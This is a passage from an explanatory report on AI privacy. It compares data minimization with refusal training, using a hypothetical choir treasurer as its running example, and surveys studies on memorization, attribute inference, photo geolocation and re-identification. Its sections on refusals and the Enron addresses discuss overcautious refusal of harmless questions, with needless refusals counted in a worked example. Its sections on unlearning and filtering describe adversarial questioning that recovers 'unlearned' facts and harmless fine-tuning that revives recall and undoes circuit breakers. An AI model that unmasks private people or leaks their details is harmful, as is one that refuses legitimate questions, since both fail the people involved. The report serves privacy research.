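Feldman's result concerns labels, such as a diagnosis. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extend it to irrelevant details in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They construct tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must retain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. In one task, all members of a group share a few features and differ at random in the rest. A single example doesn't show which features the group shares, so a model trained on only one example from a group has to keep all of that example's features.

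Brown and colleagues name two crucial conditions for this. The examples must mix useful and irrelevant information, and the learning algorithm must be unable to tell them apart. A letter about a rare disease can meet both. If the patient is a retired harbour pilot, the occupation might be a coincidence or the first sign that something in harbours causes the disease. Deleting the occupation protects the patient but could remove a clue to the cause.

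The patient's phone number doesn't meet the second condition. A developer knows before training that the digits have nothing to do with the disease, and can delete or mask them. The model then has less to retain and loses nothing that would help with the next patient.

Minimization does reduce a language model's capability in a narrow sense, because the model is trained to predict every token. A model that hasn't memorized Oduya's number will be worse at predicting a new page that contains it, which is what the developer wants.

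Even for diseases, the need to memorize shrinks as examples accumulate. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied simplified tasks in which a model must recognize members of a group. In one, the information it must retain about its training examples falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of examples from that group, so ten patients would require about a tenth as much memorization as one. In another, each additional example cuts the amount to about a quarter of what it was. The researchers proved these results for simple classification problems and argue only informally that language models face many similar ones. If language models do, collecting more letters about a rare disease could reduce both the privacy risk and the capability lost to filtering, although it would also mean collecting more patients'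 data.

### What a model no longer knows about people

The loss of capability is easier to measure for facts about particular people. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The model BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted all the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on questions that had many supporting documents before the deletion.

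More recent work adds the effect of model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Their formula for the quality of the answers is

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c),

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of published works on the topic, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 of the models. A larger model can therefore partly make up for having fewer documents. That helps with minor poets, but it may also help the model learn about private people whose details survive a filter. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models have stored most rare facts but often have trouble recalling them. A fact that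 a model fails to give in answer to one question may therefore still be in its weights.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested the extreme case by replacing every name they could detect, including people, places and organizations, with a placeholder such as "PERSON184". They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether names were replaced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one pair of 1.7-billion-weight models trained on 20 billion tokens.

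| Test | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Facts with supporting text (LAMA) | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The model lost nearly all its knowledge of named people and things but got better at using text supplied with the question, so it may suit a system that looks everything up. However, the researchers fine-tuned the models separately for each test and also replaced names in the second model's prompts. The largest models they trained had only three billion weights, so the gains may not appear in much larger ones.

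The method also protects private people less well than the table suggests. The name tagger missed about 13% of names, and Cohen and colleagues think the missed names were more often rare. Missing rare names matters little for general knowledge, but most private people have names that are rare in the training data. The researchers also deliberately kept numbers, so Oduya's phone number could remain in the text beside a placeholder for her name.

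*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a less drastic approach, in which software extracts facts about named people and things into a database and the model learns to look them up. Training excludes the retrieved facts from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In the tests, this approach made the model's factual statements more accurate without reducing its understanding of language. A developer could delete a person's entry without retraining the model, but any mention the software failed to extract would still be in the training text.

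### Telling public people from private ones

A filter could keep most of this knowledge if it could tell public figures, such as prime ministers, from private individuals, such as choir treasurers. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is designed to do this from context. Another option is entity linking, which Kandpal and colleagues used to count documents in their trivia study. It matches names in a text to entries in a reference database such as Wikidata, so a filter could keep the names that match and mask the rest.

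This would go wrong when people share a name. If a novelist is also called Marta Oduya, the software might link the treasurer's page to the novelist's entry and leave the treasurer's details in place. The software would also mask a village councillor who has no entry, even though voters have a legitimate interest in the councillor's decisions. Counting mentions instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a private phone number copied into 50 directories would look public.

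A general-purpose model should include a politician's voting record but not their home address or their children's school. It would therefore make more sense to filter by the kind of detail as well as by the person. Such a filter could mask private contact details for everyone, keep public roles and published work, and use entity linking only for the cases in between, such as dates of birth. The studies above did not test this approach, so its error rate is unknown.

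### Models trained on filtered corpora

A model trained on filtered text may do worse because of what the filter removed or because it trained on less text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) separated these effects. They removed pages from a web corpus if the site's owner had asked AI crawlers to stay away, which cut the corpus by 8%. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. Both models had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens each, so only the choice of text differed.

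Across ten general tests, the filtered model averaged 42.8% and the unfiltered one 42.5%. Without one test, Winogrande, the filtered model would be about 0.3 points behind, so the results show no clear difference. Also removing 1,158 news publishers left the average at 42.6%, probably because other sites republish or repeat the news. But the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead. In a separate experiment, adding the excluded medical sites back late in training improved medical knowledge.

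This suggests that a developer with plenty of text can drop 8% of it and train on other pages instead, with little loss of general ability. A company with a few thousand records can't replace them so easily, which is why dropping whole chats did so much damage in the coding experiment by Tyagi and colleagues.

Licensing filters can remove far more. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes a collection of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two models trained on it, each with seven billion weights, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and similar training budgets. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show that licensed text is enough for a leading model today. In a controlled comparison, models trained on the collection also performed much better than models trained on Common Corpus,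 which is about as large but has less English text, or on KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents. The mix of text therefore matters as well as the amount.

However, an open licence does not guarantee privacy. The Common Pile includes court decisions and years of public chat logs, which can contain personal details. Its results therefore show how well a model can perform without most of the web, but they do not show how well it would perform without personal information.

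The Swiss Apertus models come closer to a test of privacy filtering. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers removed personal information, toxic content and text from sites that had opted out, and the resulting models were the strongest open models of their size on multilingual tests. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that the latest eight-billion-weight version leads on knowledge among models of its class whose developers also publish their data and code. They acknowledge that such models still trail those whose developers release only the weights. The privacy filter may have little to do with that gap, because the models also differ in their other data, languages, computation and later training.

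### How little data a model needs

Some researchers have turned the legal principle of minimization into a mathematical problem. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, look for the smallest set of entries in a table that satisfies

loss(model trained on the kept entries) − loss(model trained on all entries) ≤ α,

where α is the loss in quality that the developer will accept. They allow a different choice of entries for each person, since one applicant's medical history may matter to a decision when another's doesn't. On a bank's marketing data about 11,162 customers, they could remove more than 80% of the entries for a 2% drop in accuracy.

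Removing that much data protected the customers less than one might expect. Facts about a person tend to be correlated, so someone who obtained the reduced table could often reconstruct missing entries from the remaining ones. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, therefore includes possible attackers in its framework, along with the points at which a developer can remove data.

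The approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single task on which to measure the loss in quality. Its developer would also have to retrain a large model to test each choice of data.

### The cost of running the filters

Filtering also takes computation. A classifier needs more than pattern rules do, but running a model takes only about a third as much computation per weight and token as training it. A classifier the size of the one used by Rathi and Radford would therefore add several percent to the computation needed to train their largest model, but well under 1% for a model with 70 billion weights.

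Entity linking is slower than pattern matching but feasible. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues needed about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes on one machine with 128 processor cores. At about four bytes per token, about 30 such machines could process a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in the same time. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that rewriting costs more than 150 times as much as running the Privacy Filter, so rewriting makes more sense for a small set of patient letters than for a whole web corpus.

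## What can a model reveal about people whose details it never saw?

Even if a developer deletes every mention of Marta Oduya before training, a chatbot may still infer her age and town from her forum posts or read her phone number on the choir's web page, because neither requires the model to have memorized anything about her.

### Inferring details from what people write

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first systematic test of inference. They collected 5,814 public comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes by hand: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Nine language models then guessed the same attributes from the comments alone. The human labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine in hard cases.

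The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the readers' answer with its first guess in 85.5% of cases and with one of its first three guesses in 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), and it scored 86.2% on location. Larger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion weights and 66% with 70 billion. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

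These figures measure agreement with careful readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. Staab and colleagues also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and counted only the 1,066 labels that the readers were fairly sure of. A typical person's comments would probably give a model less evidence.

### Why deleting personal records barely helps

In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 infers that the commuter is in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this unusual turn. A model can learn where hook turns are common from driving guides and travel articles, without any record of the commuter.

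Clues like this add up. If two clues are independent, then

odds after the clues = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2,

where each ratio says how much more common the clue is among people who live in a town than among people who don't. Suppose one in 100 forum users lives in a certain town, so the odds are 1 to 99. Oduya complains about a tram line that residents are 30 times as likely to mention, and describes a school reunion that they are ten times as likely to mention. The odds become 300 to 99, or a probability of about 75%. A language model doesn't necessarily do this sum, but the example shows what knowledge the guess requires. All the numbers are about the town, and none are about Oduya. To prevent the guess, a developer would have to remove what the model knows about trams, schools and local speech.

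Two checks by Staab and colleagues support this explanation. They gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments from their collection, and the models could not reproduce the rest, except for a few widely copied items such as jokes and web addresses. This rules out word-for-word memorization, but not every other way a model might have learned about these users. They also gave GPT-4 a few facts about people in US census data, and it predicted their birthplace, income and sex almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records from the same survey.

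Scrubbing the text that a model reads helps only partly. After a commercial tool blanked out places, dates, ages, organizations and other details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest attributes, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, because inferring those depended on dialect and context that the tool left in place.

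### Locating photographs

Models can make similar inferences from pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on photographs without location metadata. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, placing 61% of images resembling social media posts within one kilometre of where they were taken. About 85% of those images contained text, such as a sign. On 500 random street views from around the world, GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometres, so the 61% is a poor guide to how well it would locate a photo of an ordinary road.

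Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested reasoning models on 525 ordinary photographs and found that they could still infer locations after metadata and obvious identifiers were removed. General features of a scene mainly helped the models narrow down the region, while small local details helped more with the exact place. People may find it hard to judge which details those are. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 located 50 private selfies far more accurately than non-experts did.

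### From clues to a name

Inference becomes more dangerous when it reveals a person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a model with web search a summary of each person's posts. The model named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

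Re-identification rates are much lower for a broader group. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found verified matches for 43 of them, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) searched the same interviews and built its benchmark from 53 of them. Lermen and colleagues matched 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, which a search tool can compare with published papers. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much someone says and how much about them is already public.

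Wrong names can do harm too, and they become more common when few accounts have a match to find. Lermen and colleagues express the share of correct names as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, the model matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong person. Of the accounts without a match, it names somebody for a share F. If T is 50%, and M and F are both 5%, then 91% of the names it gives are right when every account has a match, but only 9% are right when one account in 100 does.

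In a test on divided Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues report that a cautious setting would still find the match for 9% of the accounts that have one, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because it requires that no more than about one in a million accounts without a match be wrongly matched, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts.

### Where training data still matters

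Some re-identification does depend on what a model learned in training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them web search or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model could not have memorized them.

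However, the model needed information about the reviewers from elsewhere. The researchers separately had the model rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by inactive users.

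Deleting phone numbers from the training data would not change this. Leaving out a person's published writing, or masking the name attached to it, probably would change it, though Desai and colleagues did not test either. For a scientist, masking the name would also remove the model's knowledge of who did the research. Most private people have probably published too little for models to recognize them, but models are quickly getting better at it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments, while Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, named 31%.

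Wen and Li measured how much search adds to what models already know. They generated 822 interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and removed the direct identifiers. The strongest models with search named 47–48% of these people. Without search, three models with downloadable weights named 15–28%.

One of the three, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, often put the right name into a search query before any result had supplied it. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the model still got 81% right. Where the name had first appeared in a search result, it got only 25% right without search. Minimization might reduce the identifications a model can make without search, but it can't do much about names that a search supplies. The test covers only people with a public presence, so its percentages do not apply to everyone.

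### Reading details at the time of use

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the software gives the model a context, which is the question plus any other text the software has fetched. If a search tool adds the choir's page to the context, the model can copy Oduya's number from it, even if the weights retain nothing about her.

Filtering an address out of the training data therefore doesn't stop a model with search from reporting it. Filtering may not make the model worse at finding the address on a page either, since the models that Cohen and colleagues trained without names got better at answering questions from a supplied passage. In Wen and Li's experiment, when a search result contained the right person's name, the models identified that person in 91% of cases.

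Connected accounts and uploaded files can give a model details that are not on the open web. For this reason, Desai and colleagues mostly avoided chat apps and coding tools in their experiment. In an early run, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when asked who wrote a text. The account holder was the author, but the correct answer was not evidence that the model could recognize the writing.

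Social media companies can also connect an assistant to their users' posts. Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that after a woman shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, Meta's assistant began prompting her to look into information about her family. The posts may have been visible before, but an assistant that gathers them makes them much easier to find.

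Many assistants also store memories of earlier chats, which can combine both routes. Suppose an assistant remembers that Oduya is on kidney dialysis and writes to the choir that she can't rehearse on Tuesdays, Thursdays or Saturdays. The message doesn't mention an illness, but the schedule may suggest one. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this kind of leak by having a second model read only the outgoing message and give up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

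### Does recall still matter?

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy researchers focus too much on memorization and too little on these other routes. They used a language model to classify 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025.

| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of users' chats through the provider | 43.6% |
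| Inference of personal attributes | 5.8% |
| Leakage through agents and their context | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered public details | 0.2% |

The first two subjects make up 92% of the papers, but only the first concerns what a model retains from training. Much of the second covers ways to avoid giving data to a central provider, such as running models on a user's own device. The count also begins years before chatbots could search the web, and the number of papers on a risk does not measure its harm. Still, 8% is a small share for inference, agents and search combined, given how well models now do at these tasks.

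Recall remains a separate harm, especially for text that was never public. A search tool can't find a clinic's letters if they aren't online, and a model can't infer their exact wording from clues. If the clinic fine-tunes a model on the letters and releases the model, it may be an outsider's only way to reach them. Nobody could have looked up the invented drug names in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues either. Mireshghallah and Li themselves accept that fine-tuning poses a real risk of memorization.

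Recall also matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights. If the choir takes down its page, search tools should eventually stop finding Oduya's number there, but a model that has memorized the number will keep it. A company that runs its own model can switch off search or block an answer, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Removing the number before training protects Oduya whether the company runs the model or people download it, though only against recall. To cover inference and search as well, a developer needs a measure that acts on the answer itself, such as refusal training.

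## Can data minimization replace refusal training?

Data minimization can replace refusal training only for details that a model can't get outside its training data. If a filter removes every copy of Marta Oduya's phone number, the model has nothing to recall, so training it to decline makes little difference. But if the model can read her number on a web page or guess her illness from a message, a refusal may be her only protection. Refusal training can't fully replace minimization either, because a model that declines to give out a number may still have it in its weights.

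### What refusal training changes

In refusal training, developers show a model requests for private details paired with suitable replies, or they score the model's own replies and reward refusals. Both methods act on what the model writes and don't check whether it still retains the details, so it can learn to decline without forgetting them.

The chance that a single request brings out a detail is

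(1 − r) × q,

where r is the probability that the model refuses and q is the probability that its answer contains the detail if it doesn't refuse. Refusal training raises r, and minimization lowers the part of q that comes from recall.

Suppose a model has memorized Oduya's number, so q is 0.9, and it refuses 99% of requests. One request then has a 0.9% chance of revealing the number, and 100 requests have a chance of about 60% if the refusals are independent. In practice, a model may refuse one wording every time and answer another every time. If a filter has removed the number from the training data, q is about one in ten billion, and the model could answer every request with almost no risk of revealing it. If the model has a search tool that finds the choir's page, q may be close to 1 whatever the developer removed from the training data, and the risk then depends on r.

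Refusals can also be mistakes. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 questions about people are requests for private details, and the rest are harmless, such as those about public figures. A model that refuses 95% of the private questions and 5% of the others will make 95 justified refusals and 95 needless ones. Filters make the same kind of mistake before training, for example by deleting a politician's biography. That mistake is harder to notice, because the user may get a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal.

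### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle privacy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes an earlier version as restricting sensitive personal data but allowing models to transform it. Under a rule like that, a model shouldn't give Oduya's number to a stranger, but it could sort a members' list that the choir's secretary had pasted in. When OpenAI released that earlier version, it wrote that its model should never give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy, but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully.

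The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganized the document around five values, including minimizing harm. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a new section covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools. Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in practice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

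Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model to be helpful to users and society while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Its ethical standards include both privacy and the right to access information, as an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) points out. These can conflict when someone asks about a public figure.

These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Cornelißen concludes that only practical use will show how closely they follow it. A useful privacy test would measure both how often a model gives out a private person's details and how often it declines a reasonable question about a public figure, because a model could achieve a low leak rate by refusing to discuss anybody.

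### More addresses, similar refusal rates

Zhang and Mireshghallah asked three models for the email addresses of real Enron employees. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights, refused 86% of the requests. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, refused 13%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 9%. The researchers counted replies as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I cannot", so the figures may include some cases where a model didn't know the address.

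The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 factual questions with short answers, most of them about obscure subjects. None of the questions or answers contained an email address. They used reinforcement learning, scoring correct answers high and wrong answers low. Afterwards, they asked the models for the same 200 addresses.

| Model | Recalled before | Recalled after | Refused before | Refused after |
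|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 31 addresses to 74. When asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, the models produced none before, during or after the training. When simply asked to list Enron addresses, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 50 real ones before the training and 83 after. The share of its listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%, so the increase was not just the result of more lucky guesses.

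Fewer refusals can't account for most of this increase. Qwen3-8B answered about 1.4 times as many requests as before, but it recalled ten times as many addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before. Scores on a short general knowledge test also held steady. A developer who checked only refusals and general ability before releasing the new version would have missed the change.

The way this kind of training works suggests a reason. The software compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. If all the answers are equally wrong, there is no better one to reinforce, so the model learns mostly from facts it can already produce some of the time. This strengthens its recall of those facts, and the effect may carry over to email addresses.

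Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal information, but their example asks for a named person's birthday. The answers come from Wikipedia, so the training exposed nothing private. Still, practice at recalling facts about little-known people may transfer more easily to recalling addresses than practice at mathematics, a more common subject for this kind of training.

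Some of the increase may also reflect how the researchers measured it. They report the version of each model that recalled the most during training, which favours a large difference. The invented addresses contained two-digit numbers, which makes them harder to guess than a real address based on a nickname, so some of the gain may come from better guessing. The three models also differ in design and training data as well as size. The study covers one kind of detail from one American company, so it doesn't show that models would reveal phone numbers or diagnoses in the same way.

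### Training a model to leave names out

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model on sensitive records can try to repair it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares four remedies, mainly on about 26,000 German hospital discharge letters. The models learned to write each patient's follow-up plan. The names in the letters were irrelevant to this task and did not appear in the target answers.

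One remedy was preference training, which uses pairs of texts and teaches a model to favour one over the other. Here the preferred text, m, had its personal details masked, and the rejected text, o, was the original. The usual loss for this method is

−log σ(β × [log(p(m) / p₀(m)) − log(p(o) / p₀(o))]),

where p is a text's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability before preference training began, β sets how strongly the model responds, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the masked text gains probability relative to the original. As with refusals, the model can achieve this without forgetting the name.

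The other remedies were differential privacy during fine-tuning, unlearning afterwards, and regularization, which added a penalty on personal details to the fine-tuning. To test them, Szep and colleagues gave each model the text just before a name, sampled 32 continuations, and counted how often the right name appeared. They also separately counted any name from the letters, even if it belonged to a different letter. The table shows totals, including repeats, for two sizes of Meta's Llama model.

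| Method | Right name, 1 billion weights | Any name, 1 billion weights | Right name, 8 billion weights | Any name, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82 | 1,940 | 478 | 1,781 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71 | 1,604 | 226 | 5,469 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 91 | 161 | 264 | 1,177 |
| Unlearning | 43 | 1,587 | 202 | 1,195 |
| Preference training | 42 | 1,163 | 14 | 18 |

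Preference training worked very well on the larger model, although the score for its follow-up plans fell from 0.74 to 0.70. On the smaller model, preference training lowered the count of correct names, but differential privacy did far better on the count of any name. Across training runs with different random seeds, the count of any name averaged 1,343 with preference training, 1,562 without it, and 327 with differential privacy. The counts behind the first two averages varied by more than 1,000 between runs, so the difference between those averages means little. The figures for the larger model appear to come from a single run.

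On the discharge letters, regularization made the small model reveal the right name far more often. With greedy decoding, it did so once after ordinary fine-tuning and 2,006 times with regularization, although only 17 different names were involved. The model that combined differential privacy with preference training produced 155 names on the broader measure, about as few as differential privacy alone, but it gave the right name 107 times, compared with 42 for preference training alone. On a synthetic set of financial texts, preference training cut the number of names from 3,601 to 2,616 but also lowered accuracy on the main task from 87% to 79%.

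Without fine-tuning, the larger Llama model gave the right name 478 times, more than twice as often as after fine-tuning. The letters are private hospital records, so the original model had presumably never trained on them. It must have guessed, perhaps because many of the names are common or because the preceding text revealed them. The counts therefore include many correct guesses, so they don't measure how much the fine-tuned models had memorized.

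The preference-trained model gave fourteen correct names, far fewer than the untouched model got by guessing, so it had apparently learned to avoid writing names at all, whether it remembered them or not. That protects patients from an ordinary user, but it is a change in behaviour, much like a refusal. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results are a reason to test such a model again after any further training.

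Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the small model produced it. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, and the model memorized those only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Removing repeats may therefore help less in records like these than in web text, though all the guessing makes the comparison uncertain.

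Preference training also depends on detection, because someone has to find the names to make the masked texts. A hospital that has found them could mask them before fine-tuning without losing anything the model needs for follow-up plans. The four remedies in the study did not include scrubbing, so the results don't show whether masking names before fine-tuning works better than preference training afterward.

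### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to go further than a refusal. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether it does. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors.

On ordinary questions, several of the methods made the model behave much like one that had never trained on those two authors. With adversarial questions designed to get round the unlearning, the researchers recovered at least part of the answer in 73–84% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Ordinary questions in seven other languages recovered only about 3%, so the result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries.

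The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged the answers, and even a small amount of the right information counted as a leak. When people checked ten answers, they agreed with the automatic judgement on seven. The test also involved only two authors and one small model. But the gap between 3% and 73% is much too large to come from judging errors alone, so developers have good reason not to treat unlearning as deletion.

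### Removing the text before training

Research on dangerous knowledge offers stronger evidence for acting on the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could be relevant to weapons, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' knowledge with fairly harmless questions on related biology. The study concerns knowledge of a subject rather than of individual people.

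The filter first checked documents against a list of keywords, and about 92% contained too few of them to matter and passed. The strictest version dropped the rest, while a milder one sent some of them to a classifier for a closer check. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the unfiltered text and then applied circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. The two approaches worked about equally well on ordinary questions, but the filtered models held up better under further training. They resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary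 Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

In that last result, as with the Enron addresses, harmless training brought back something that the original model had stored but rarely showed. Recall stayed at zero for the invented addresses in Zhang and Mireshghallah's study, which are the nearest equivalent to filtered text because the models had never trained on them. A direct test would be to pretrain one model with the Enron emails and another without them, then give both the same further training.

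O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but works badly for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. If this distinction between knowledge and tendencies is right, filtering should work fairly well for phone numbers, which usually come from a few pages, but badly for a model's willingness to compile a file on a stranger, which no particular set of documents contains.

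A page that the filter misses matters more for a phone number than for a whole subject like biology. But removing a phone number is harder to undo. Someone who wants to put the biology back can gather other texts about it, while only text that contains Oduya's number can teach a model the digits, and anyone who has that text already has the number.

In the same experiment, filtering did not stop models from answering well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No model resisted further training combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection. Filtering need not interfere with refusal training, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could still learn to refuse questions on the missing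 subject.

The study did not compare filtering with ordinary refusals because its models had no chat training, so it used circuit breaking as the comparison. Another limit is that the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, which measure general knowledge of a subject better than they measure recall of one exact string.

### Private numbers and public lives

For a private person's phone number in a web scrape, minimization should come first. If the filter finds the copies, minimization works however a request is worded and still works after later training. Refusal training is a useful second layer because it doesn't depend on finding the copies. A model can learn not to give out private people's phone numbers in general, without its developer keeping a list of numbers to protect.

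The two measures also tend to fail for different reasons. Filters miss numbers because of how a page presents them, while refusals fail because of how somebody words a request. Suppose the filter leaves 5% of people's numbers in the data, and the model answers 5% of requests for a private number. If those failures are unrelated, a request for a random person's number succeeds at most once in 400 times. The rate could be higher for some people, for example because both measures may work less well in a language that the developer tested less.

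A public figure's biography calls for relying more on refusal training than on data filtering. A filter can mask a minister's private contact details but should leave the rest of the biography in place. Whether to discuss the minister's illness, for example, is a matter of judgement and may depend on whether the minister has spoken about it publicly. A model can take that into account more easily than a filter that works through billions of pages.

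### Inference and search

When a model infers Oduya's town from her forum posts, it uses general knowledge that no reasonable filter would remove. Training the model to decline is one of the developer's few options, but it is hard to tell which requests it should decline. Someone who asks where the writer of a text probably lives may be a stalker or a historian with an old letter. Refusing every such question would block a lot of legitimate work, and refusing only the ones that look hostile would miss stalkers who ask politely.

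Search results raise a different difficulty, because people often publish information on web pages for others to use. The choir published Oduya's number so that people could ring her about subscriptions. A model that refuses to read it out protects very little, since anyone with the same search tool could find the page. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous biology, arguing that users can find whatever a model can find with a search tool.

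Gathering many scattered details about one person is more worrying than reading out one of them, because doing it by hand would take a person much longer. A rule for such gathering would therefore have to depend on the purpose and extent of a request as well as the type of detail. OpenAI's new section on memories and tools at least covers the right material, because details from a connected calendar or an earlier chat were never in the training data.

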